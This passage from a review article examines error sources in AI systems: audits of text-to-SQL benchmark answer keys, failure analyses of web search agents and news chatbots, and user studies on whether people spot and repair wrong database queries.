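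*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to text-to-SQL. It treats every value in the small tables as an unknown and translates both queries into logical conditions on those unknowns. It adds the condition that the results must differ, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting all the conditions. If one query asks for rows with an id above 1 and the other for rows with an id above 2, the solver finds an id of 2, because only the first query returns that row. SpotIt then runs both queries on the resulting database to confirm that their results differ.

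If the solver finds no such values, the queries are equivalent for all databases up to that size, though they might differ on a larger one. SpotIt extends *VeriEQL* (2024), an earlier checker, to cover more operations on dates and text. This raised the share of query pairs it could analyse from about 85% to about 95%. For the remaining pairs, SpotIt keeps the benchmark's verdict.

Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt to recheck the queries that execution accuracy had accepted from ten text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's development set. SpotIt searched for differences from the reference query using up to five rows per table, which usually took a few seconds. Rejecting every query it could distinguish from the reference lowered the systems' scores by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. For the system with the highest official score, raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences,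 but raising it beyond three added few.

The researchers examined 50 of the differences for that system, a version of CSC-SQL whose score had fallen by 12.5 points, from 71.3% to 58.8%. The reference query was at fault in 64% of them, the system was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. The system's own hidden errors therefore account for only about 3 of the 12.5 points, though an estimate from 50 cases is rough. The drop does not mean that 10% or more of the accepted queries were wrong.

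One faulty reference query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal antibody level. It should have excluded two codes for normal results, but a mistake in its condition made it exclude only one. It still returned the right birthday on the test database. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to the reference query.

On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but SpotIt found a difference from the reference query. The reference query was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. When many independent systems agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key is therefore a likely source of the error, although systems built on similar models can share a mistake.

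### Keeping the databases realistic

The solver may find a difference that could never occur in practice. In one example, two queries for a football team's average speed rating give different results only if a rating is missing, but the real table has no missing ratings.

*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by first searching each test database for regularities, such as the range of a number, the permitted values in a category and whether a column is ever empty. The search produced 6,264 candidate rules. A language model then judged which would hold beyond the test data, and 1,916 remained, some in a looser form.

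Loosening a rule can help expose a faulty reference query. One question asked about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000", but the reference query also included incomes of exactly 8,000. The lowest income in the test database was 8,110. A rule requiring all incomes to be at least that high would have hidden the difference between the question and the reference query, so the language model relaxed it.

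On the same ten systems, scores fell by 8.7 to 12.5 points without these rules and by 6.1 to 8.8 points with them. Nearly 30% of the extra rejections therefore depended on data that the rules excluded.

One difference that survived resembles the shop's missing status filter. The question asked for the members of a student club who were studying environmental engineering. The reference query required their position to be "Member", and the generated query did not, so it would also list a secretary. Running both queries on a realistic database can show that they differ, but to know which is right, we would have to ask the club whether its secretary counts as a member.

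In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had a language model write the test data. Without seeing the reference query, the model selects the relevant tables and columns, fills them with rows that suit the question, and revises the data after an automated critique. Scoring still requires the reference query, because a generated query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the reference query on both the original database and the new one.

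When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the data, five systems lost 6.3 to 9.1 points on BIRD. GPT-5.4 had the largest loss, falling from 40.0% to 25.9% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the data. More recent models evidently produce chance matches too.

Some of these losses may be false alarms, because the invented data can break conventions that the real database follows. In a sample of 500 BIRD questions, the reference query returned nothing on 84 of the new databases. In one case it looked for "OWNER", but the model had written "owner". A generated query that ignored capitalization would then return a different result, and SynSQL would reject it even though it worked on the real data. In other cases both queries might return nothing, which would count as agreement and hide a real error.

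### Whether models make more or fewer errors than reported

For the older systems tested on BIRD, the published error counts are probably too high overall. Correcting the reference queries raised the average score by 8 points, while the manual check of SpotIt's results suggests that chance matches hid about 3 points of real errors. The two estimates come from different samples, and the second covers only one system. SpotIt and SpotIt+ also used the uncorrected answer key, so neither measured both effects.

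It is unknown whether faulty answer keys and chance matches, on balance, raise or lower scores on benchmarks other than BIRD or for the models of late 2026. Jin and colleagues did not rerun any agents on a corrected version of Spider 2.0, so its high rate of annotation errors does not show whether its scores are too high or too low. Even on BIRD, applying the same adjustment to every score would be wrong for individual systems, since four of the 16 agents did worse after correction.

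The finding that most wrong queries run without an error message is more secure. A query that a faulty key marks wrong has run successfully, so removing such cases lowers only the count of silent errors. If a fifth of the wrong queries in Hong and colleagues' experiment were actually correct, the share of silent errors would fall only from 97% to about 96%. Counting chance matches as errors would raise the share again, because those queries also ran without an error message.

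These audits reduce the number of query errors attributable to the model, but some remain, which is consistent with the view that errors move into the query. The audits also show that people find queries hard to write. Annotators counted rows twice, left out filters and misread columns, much as the models do, and some of their mistakes stayed in the answer key for years.

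## Web search: whether agents fail at finding sources or at using them

Text-to-SQL tests compare a model's query with a reference query, but a web search has no single right wording. Many searches lead to the same page, and the same search may return other pages next week. To find out why a search agent gave a wrong answer, researchers read the record of its searches and page visits, or have a language model read it. Studies from 2026 disagree sharply. Some find that agents mostly fail to find the right source, and others that agents mostly mishandle sources they already have.

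### Six chatbots and the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about articles the BBC had published the same day. The articles came from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, over 14 days in February 2026. A language model wrote each question from an article, with one right answer and four wrong ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

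The researchers also switched search off for the English questions, which came from the US and Canada service. Without search, the models scored 51–61%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, because a model can often infer something about a new event from what it knows of the people involved. With search, GPT-4o mini scored 74% and the other five models scored 89–97%. Grok 4 gained the most. Its errors fell 93%, from 12.2 to 0.8 a day out of 25 questions. GPT-5 gained the least, 31 percentage points, but still made about 73% fewer errors. These are net changes, so search may also have introduced a few errors.

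The conditions favoured search. The news was too recent for any model to remember, the BBC is prominent on the web, and the listed options helped the models. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

### The causes of 1,497 wrong answers

Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models assign a cause to every wrong answer from the main test.

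| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Found the right information but gave a malformed answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
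| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, since the top two rows make up 71.5% of the errors. Malformed answers are not really factual errors, and excluding them raises the share to 79%.

These figures mostly reflect the weaker models, since GPT-4o mini made about 43% of the errors and GPT-5 another 21%. A better model can fail differently. Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models.

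The labels are approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. For 141 errors, each judge chose a different cause, and a fixed order of priority determined the label.

A bigger limitation is that the top row combines several faults. A chatbot may find nothing relevant because it wrote a poor query, or because the search engine has not indexed the page or ranks it too low. The BBC also tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 did so in 0.2% of its answers, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. The chatbots usually found the same facts elsewhere, but if only the BBC had reported a local detail, a better query might not have helped.

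### Indian merchant mariners

One of the Hindi questions was about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%. A model that found the English reports answered from them, which Suzgun and colleagues describe as a case where "the model answers the wrong question correctly". A check against the source would have confirmed the figure, as with the shop's revenue of 550.

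Models also made errors of this kind that did not involve language, such as giving a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, or counting only the men when the question was about all cricket participants.

Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services, and models answering the Hindi questions cited the English Wikipedia more often than any other site. The models may have translated the questions into English before searching, which would put the error in the query, or searched in Hindi and received English pages first, which would put it in the ranking. Suzgun and colleagues consider both explanations possible but cannot tell which is right, because the companies do not reveal enough about their search systems. They also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

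Some of the 490 errors in this category may be due more to the answer key than to the chatbot. An answer of 10–12% is defensible as general knowledge, and it is wrong here only because the question was about one article's figure. The English reports might have been more useful to someone who just wanted to know what share of mariners are Indian.

### Wrong answers with the evidence in hand

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran eight open-weight models on five sets of hard search questions and collected 1,243 failed runs as SearchAuditBench. The runs averaged 37 tool calls each. A language model suggested where each run had gone wrong, and one of four human annotators then decided on a single cause, the earliest error that put the agent on the wrong path.

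| Cause | What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Chose, dropped or compared possible answers badly | 338 | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or inspected the decisive evidence | 284 | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that breaks a condition in the question | 238 | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a preview, a title or a weak source | 205 | 16.5% |
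| Entity–relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or role | 141 | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Guessed or answered from memory | 37 | 3.0% |

Only 22.8% of the runs failed because the agent never looked at the decisive evidence. In one of the others, the agent was asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such cube exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out even one way. Early in the run, the agent noted that 1,729 is the sum of two cubes in two ways but is not itself a cube. It still answered 1,729, an error that a better query would not have prevented.

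Liang and colleagues also report that in 25.0% of the failed runs, the right answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved. This figure may overstate how often agents failed to use a source they had found, because a name or a year can appear on a page that does not connect it to the question. The right answer appeared even in 12.4% of the runs that the annotators classed as coverage gaps.

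Coverage gaps caused a smaller share of failures among agents that searched more. The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across agents. Coverage gaps caused 29–33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16–19% for those that searched most. The agents that searched most had a larger share of failures from mishandling candidates and conditions. There were only eight agents, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern does not prove that extra searching causes the change.

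### Committing too early

*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the earliest stage at which a run could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are very hard to find, about 78% of failures began during exploration, when the agent was still choosing where to look. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for general assistants, only about 6% began there, and more failures came from putting the evidence together.

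They describe a typical failure on BrowseComp as an agent that has several plausible directions, follows one before comparing them, and then keeps finding material that fits it. To see which habits go with success, they calculated two rates for each run:

candidate rate = queries about a specific candidate / all queries

switch rate = changes of direction / all queries

If an agent writes ten queries, eight of them about specific candidates, and changes direction twice, its candidate rate is 0.8 and its switch rate is 0.2. Agents succeeded most often when both rates were high. They succeeded 25% of the time when only the candidate rate was high, and 26% when only the switch rate was. Differences in question difficulty may explain part of this, since it is also easier to think of candidates for an easy question.

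Zhou and colleagues then built a system that explores up to five directions separately before it commits to one. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on a small set of BrowseComp questions from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer gave 58.3%, so most of the improvement may have come from making more attempts. The new system needed fewer tool calls than five full runs.

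### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Liang and colleagues' 22.8% and Zhou and colleagues' 78% comes from how they classify causes. When an agent settles on a candidate too soon, Zhou and colleagues call it an exploration error, while Liang and colleagues call it candidate mismanagement. The same run could therefore count towards Zhou and colleagues' 78% and towards the 77% that Liang and colleagues don't class as retrieval failures.

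Liang and colleagues also told annotators not to treat ineffective queries as a cause. They regard a bad query as a symptom of something else, such as a poor choice of direction. An annotator could mark a query as the decisive error only if it set the agent on a path that the agent then followed.

The results also depend on which failed runs were classified. Suzgun and colleagues classified every wrong answer, while Liang and colleagues discarded 431 of their 1,674. They discarded some because the search engine returned nothing or the relevant pages would not open, and others because the answer key was faulty or the run contained several equally serious errors. If all 431 had been failures to find the evidence, which is very unlikely, their share would rise from 23% to 43%.

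Where agents fail also depends heavily on the kind of question. A news question usually names the people and places involved and asks for a single detail. A chatbot that has found the right article can get little else wrong, so most failures must occur in finding it. A BrowseComp question may describe its answer only through a list of clues, so the agent has to think of candidates and test each one against every clue.

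*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the question more directly, because it uses the same error categories for two models on four benchmarks. One category is "ineffective query", for searches that are too broad, miss the point or repeat an earlier failure. GPT-5 assigned the categories.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ineffective query, MiroThinker-30B | Ineffective query, GPT-5-mini | Stopped too early, MiroThinker-30B | Stopped too early, GPT-5-mini |
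|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 100 | 47 | 41 | 4 | 20 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 1 | 38 |
| GAIA | 103 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 41 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75 |

Ineffective queries were common on BrowseComp and rare on GAIA for both models. Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran an agent five times on each question and measured how much its queries overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BrowseComp, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first search round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA, it stayed above 0.54, which suggests that the next thing to look up was usually clear.

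The table also shows how much the model matters. GPT-5-mini tended to stop too early, while MiroThinker-30B kept going. Both had trouble with queries on BrowseComp, but a developer would need to fix different things in each agent.

Yu and colleagues' counts should be read with some caution. The labels for MiroThinker-30B add up to 106 on BrowseComp and 96 on BrowseComp-ZH, although each set has 100 tasks. The judge also found errors in some successful runs. On XBench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini answered 41 questions correctly, but the judge considered only 19 of its runs error-free.

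Also, not every "ineffective query" is necessarily badly written. In one example, the agent had to identify a band or a music video. It searched for bands with "Saint" in the name, for videos about a mother's and child's grief, and for various national tragedies, then gave up without opening a page. These searches were poor, but the agent's main problem may have been that it had no good idea what to look for.

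### Finding the page and opening it

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that the main problem for five of the six agents it examines was failing to reach the evidence, and it attributes this to the agents' queries rather than to the search program. It distinguishes agents that never got near the topic from agents that found related evidence but missed the document with the answer. The former need a new idea, and the latter need a more precise final query. Kimi K2.6 had the most trouble extracting answers from evidence it had already found.

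Labels like these depend on someone's judgment about what went wrong, so an experiment that changes only one step is more convincing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports several such experiments on agents running on Nemotron and gpt-oss models. When the agents received more results per search, the right page appeared in their results more often, but they were hardly more likely to open it, and their accuracy barely changed. In another test, every agent's first list of results included the right page, as if the query had been ideal, but in few runs did the agent open a page with the decisive evidence. Accuracy clearly changed only when the agents were given the decisive passage itself. Even then, the Nemotron agent sometimes used up its search budget without giving an answer.

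A better query would therefore not have helped these two agents much unless they also opened better pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* found a related weakness in models that answered from search previews.

Agents that search the scientific literature have a similar problem. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find papers that could inspire a given research project. About two-thirds of the right papers that an agent sees come from the first search, which uses the request exactly as written. The agent's own follow-up searches add few, and it leaves many of the right papers out of its final list. In one case, the follow-up searches narrowed to a subtopic and missed three papers that a plain search would have found. In another, a follow-up search found a paper that the plain search had ranked below 100th.

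The step that matters most again depends on the questions. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) sorts failures by whether they occur in finding, selecting or combining evidence. It concludes that agents need better retrieval on one collection, BCP-S, but better reading and reasoning on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two older sets of multi-step questions.

### Bad queries that do no lasting harm

An agent can recover from a bad search by trying again, so the number of bad queries is a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. Yu and colleagues checked every step MiroThinker-30B took, looking for technical faults such as malformed queries, wrong tool choices and pages that would not load.

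| | Faulty steps | Tasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 25% | 17% |
| GAIA | 72% | 63% |

The agent took far more faulty steps on GAIA but still answered far more of the questions. A typical fault was entering a web address in the search tool instead of opening the page. This wastes a step, but the agent can detect that it didn't get the page.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* gives another example, a system that lets agents write strict searches that return only documents meeting every condition. When a search matches nothing, as 36.8% to 53.7% of them did, the system automatically looks for the closest matches, which gives the agent new terms to try. Without this fallback, accuracy on BCP-S was 6.4 points lower. An empty result is easy to notice and repair, unlike the English reports on merchant mariners, which looked like a success.

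### Changing the wording of a question

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,092 experiments on systems that look up documents before answering. They found that even minor changes to a query can make commonly used search programs perform significantly worse. If such changes lead to different documents, some errors will depend on little more than how the query happened to be worded.

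*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tests how rewording a question affects a model's final answer. People rewrote questions from three standard sets, and the researchers measured how similar the model's new answers were to its original ones. These are the scores for QwQ-32B, where a higher score means more similar answers.

| Question set | Without retrieval | With basic retrieval |
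|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Retrieval made the answers much less stable on Natural Questions and only slightly less stable on the other two sets. A different answer is not necessarily a worse one, so these scores do not measure how many errors the rewording caused.

Both studies vary the question given to the system, but a search agent writes its own queries. *RE-Searcher* (2025) describes a test that replaces, adds or deletes one keyword in an agent's query and compares the results with those from the original query. This test can show that the results depend on a single word, but not whether the agent would have recovered with its next search.

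### Questions that are already wrong or incomplete

Some failures begin with the question the agent receives, before it has written anything. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of a set of English news questions. One article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in a document called Project 2025. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate instead. A model that matched only the topic and the number would answer 53%, but the right response was that it had insufficient information.

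The four models had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Suzgun and colleagues believe that the models accepted the user's version of events and then searched for material that fitted it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the false detail in 78% of cases but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 noticed it in 59% of cases and answered 70% correctly. The questions were deliberately misleading, so people's ordinary mistakes would probably reduce accuracy less.

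Incomplete questions cause similar trouble. For *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 questions that fit both an obscure answer and a more famous one. The agent could search the web, or ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions to find out which answer the user meant. The best of 17 models answered 13.7% correctly. When the models received the missing details at the start, the best score was 71.5%.

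The models rarely asked questions, and allowing up to 20 rounds instead of 5 raised accuracy only from 14% to 20%. Forcing a model to ask questions before it answered raised accuracy to 40%. The models in this test are mostly from 2025, and the questions are designed so that the obvious guess is wrong. Still, the result matches what Lin and colleagues found with ambiguous database questions, and a query can be well written even when it is based on the wrong reading of a question.

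### Citation mistakes in research reports

Some search systems divide the work among several models and produce a long report with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation mistakes in three such open-source systems. In each, a searcher summarizes or quotes the pages, a researcher turns that material into notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. The team started from unsupported sentences in the final report and worked backwards to the component that had introduced the mistake.

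| System | Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | Mistakes from the orchestrator | Mistakes from the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% |

In AI-Q, about 31% of the mistakes were claims that the component's own material did not support, and most of the others were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of the mistakes were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. As in Fan and colleagues' tests of cited claims, the model could find a real source and still misreport it.

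These results do not rule out query errors by the searcher, because Hirsch and colleagues tested only whether each component was faithful to the material it received. The study also covers only 20 report topics, and the automatic judge matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

### The share of errors due to query writing

The share of errors that come from query writing depends on whether the term includes deciding what to look for. If it does, then by Yu and colleagues' labels it accounts for about half of the errors on BrowseComp (48% for GPT-5-mini and 53% for MiroThinker-30B), but only 6% and 8% on GAIA. Liang and colleagues' figure for coverage gaps, 23%, is a rough comparison for hard search questions in general. It includes agents that stopped too soon but leaves out bad queries that the annotators treated as symptoms of another error.

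Failure to find sources therefore probably accounts for a quarter to a half of the errors when the agent has to work out what to look for, and under a tenth when the next step is clear. Zhou and colleagues' 78% is too high an estimate of this share because it can include cases where the agent searched well enough but settled on a candidate answer too soon.

If query writing means only choosing the words for a search that already has the right aim, the share must be smaller, but it can't be calculated from these labels. The most direct test would be to rewrite only the queries in failed runs and count how many answers became right.

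For the news chatbots, query writing could account for up to about 71.5% of the remaining errors, because the labels do not separate it from indexing and ranking. The test without search puts a limit on how many errors can have moved into the query. On the English questions, Grok 4 made 7% as many errors with search as without it, and GPT-5 made 27% as many. Even if bad queries caused all the remaining errors, at most 7% of Grok 4's original errors and 27% of GPT-5's can have moved into the query, and search removed the rest. The failure counts for BrowseComp and similar benchmarks have no matching results without search, so they show why agents still fail but not how many errors retrieval moved.

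## Whether people notice a wrong query

A wrong query does less harm if someone notices it before acting on the answer. How likely they are to notice depends on whether they can see the query and read it. A manager may receive only the sentence "Revenue was 550". A shop assistant may also see the SQL but be unable to read it, while an analyst can check it line by line. Query errors could therefore be harder to notice than fabricated facts for the manager but not for the analyst.

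### People who see only the answer

The closest evidence on people in the manager's position comes from an experiment with general-knowledge questions rather than database results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI model. Half of the responses were wrong. Each response came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

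| What came with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the overall rates. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

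People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, 70% of the time compared with 83% for consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When given a wrong answer, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they did not. Some of this difference may arise because careful people are more likely to open sources.

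The links led to real pages that mostly had the right information, so opening one could expose a false answer. A link to the shop's database would only lead back to the 550, so it might reassure the manager but could not reveal a contradiction. Kim and colleagues did not test this case.

### Explaining the query in plain language

Someone who cannot read SQL needs the query in another form. *SQLucid* (2024) describes an interface that turns each part of a query into a short sentence. It uses fixed grammar rules instead of a language model, so the explanation describes what the query really does. For the shop's query with the wrong date, it would look roughly like this:

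1. In table orders.
2. Keep the records where the status is completed.
3. Keep the records where the shipping date is in March.
4. Return the sum of the amounts.

A user who asked about orders placed in March could notice the words "shipping date". The missing status filter would be harder to catch, because the user would have to notice that a step is absent. The unnecessary join would appear as a step that merges orders with items, which sounds harmless. SQLucid can also show the data after each step, where the user could see order 2 listed twice.

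An earlier system, *DIY* (Narechania and colleagues, 2021), shows the result of each step of a query on a small sample of the data. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports that people in DIY's exploratory study checked queries by inspecting the steps and editing the sample, but some struggled to follow the explanations of joins.

A user study compared SQLucid with DIY and with MISP, which asks multiple-choice questions about the query. The 30 participants were university students, and half had never used SQL. They had ten minutes with each interface to work on eight questions. All three interfaces used SmBoP, an old model whose first query was right only about half the time.

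| Interface | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks with a right query | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.8 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.3 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.4 |

People using DIY were fairly confident even though a third of the queries they settled on were wrong. The SQLucid interface nearly closed the gap between students who had never used SQL, who solved 5.4 tasks on average, and the five experts, who solved 5.9.

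Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the sentences. In a follow-up with eight people, 81.6% of completed tasks were right with the sentences alone and 84.3% with the full interface. The other features mainly saved time, raising the number of completed tasks from 4.9 to 6.4. The developers ran these tests and rebuilt the two rival interfaces themselves.

### Repairing wrong queries

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, found much less benefit from such aids. Their user study, which first appeared in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (2023), had 26 participants, of whom nine were SQL novices, ten intermediate and seven experienced. Each had 45 minutes to repair queries written by three models that are now very old. Every query was wrong, and the software randomly assigned each one to plain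 editing or to one of three aids.

| Interface | Queries repaired correctly | Participants who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing of the SQL | 55% | 7 |
| DIY's step-by-step explanations | 56% | 13 |
| SQLVis, a diagram of the query | 60% | 5 |
| MISP's conversation | 53% | 1 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Difficulty mattered far more. Participants repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones.

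Ning and colleagues did not measure how often people found an error but failed to repair it. In a questionnaire, most participants considered DIY effective for finding errors, but half did not think it useful for repairing them. DIY's menus let users replace a wrong column but not add a missing clause, so a user who noticed that the shop query lacked a status filter would still have had to write the filter in SQL. SQLucid lets users add a step in plain language, which may partly explain its better results.

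The study also left out some errors that people may have missed. If a participant moved on without changing a query, the researchers counted it as skipped and removed it from the data, even though the participant may have thought the query was right. This affected fewer than 10% of the queries.

It is also unclear which errors people repair best. Participants repaired 61% of the queries with a wrong filter value in one breakdown and 33% in another.

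### Choosing a result instead of a query

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that doesn't show people the query. A language model writes many candidate queries, and each one's initial probability is the share of attempts that produced it. The system then builds a small database on which the candidates return different results. A person sees the question, the data and the results, and picks the right result. The system raises the probability of the queries that return it, and repeats with new data if the right query is still uncertain.

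For the question about completed orders placed in March, two invented orders are enough to separate the correct query from the three wrong ones.

| Order | Status | Amount | Ordered | Shipped | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | completed | 10 | 5 March | 2 April | 2 |
| B | cancelled | 3 | 10 March | never | 1 |

Suppose the model initially favours the query that uses the shipping date. The person sees the results 10, 13, 20 and "no value", and picks 10 because order A is the only completed order from March.

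| Candidate query | Probability before | Result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the shipping date | 40% | no value | 9% |
| Correct | 30% | 10 | 84% |
| Without the status filter | 20% | 13 | 4% |
| Joined to the items table | 10% | 20 | 2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem:

new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of the person's choice if that query is correct

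Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick an option at random. There are five options here, including "none of the above", so a person picks the right result 76% of the time and each wrong one 6% of the time. The correct query therefore has a weight of 0.30 × 0.76 = 0.228. The other three have a combined weight of 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.042. Dividing 0.228 by the total, 0.270, gives the correct query a probability of 84%. If the person also chose correctly on a second database that separates all four queries, that probability would rise to about 99%.

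The system generates many large random databases and keeps the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. It then removes rows in small batches, trying to keep the database informative, until at most 30 remain.

Eleven university students with no SQL experience tested the system on 240 questions from the Spider benchmark, using databases that averaged about eight rows. The system chose the right query for 75% of the questions, the same accuracy as the benchmark's original expert annotators. Codex, the old OpenAI model that wrote the candidate queries, scored 59% on its own. The improvement over Codex was largest on the second-hardest group of questions, where the system scored 73%, Codex 43% and the experts 63%.

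The method tied with the experts, but the experts had no candidate queries to start from. The researchers also used their own system to create the answer key, correcting 61 of the 240 original annotations, which may have favoured the method. Individual students picked the right result only 72% of the time, so the method benefits from combining several answers. For 12% of the questions, none of the model's candidates was correct, so no choice of result could have led to a correct query.

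Small examples can also expose errors that experts overlook. One query was meant to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. It listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names on both lists. The mistake is hard to see in the SQL but obvious in an example where Alice Jones has only a dog, Alice Smith has only a cat, and the result includes "Alice".

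The method cannot supply missing definitions. If the question had asked only for March revenue, someone who didn't know whether the shop counts cancelled orders could not have chosen between 10 and 13. Some students also found the work boring or struggled with the arithmetic.

*PleaSQLarify* (2026) uses a related approach, in which the user narrows down the candidates by deciding on individual features of the query. Its 12 test users all had some familiarity with SQL, so the test cannot show whether the approach works for people without it.

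### People who can read SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng studied 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote queries they could edit, and ten wrote their own. Both groups answered the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark, with hints about which columns to use.

The people using the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. The tool also kept timing out for one person, which accounts for 11 of the tool group's 65 wrong answers.

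Excluding submissions with no answer, 34 of the tool users' 54 wrong queries (63%) ran and returned a plausible result, compared with 26 of 42 (62%) for people who wrote their own SQL. So silent errors are about as common among the wrong queries that people write themselves.

One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, and it returned 39 instead of 21. The query was on the screen, and all four could read SQL.

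Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. Tool users said something positive, such as that the query looked correct, during 23 tasks and got 10 of those wrong. Confusion was a better guide, as tool users got 31% of tasks right when they voiced it and 67% when they did not. These figures come from only four tool users whose recordings were clear enough to analyse.

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, half of them SQL beginners, to repair difficult queries that ran but did not do what the task required. On most tasks the participants could use newer models, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, through ChatGPT. They completed 32 of these 43 tasks within the time limit, but 9 of the 32 repaired queries were still wrong. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 debug the same queries without a person, it got 90–100%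 right.

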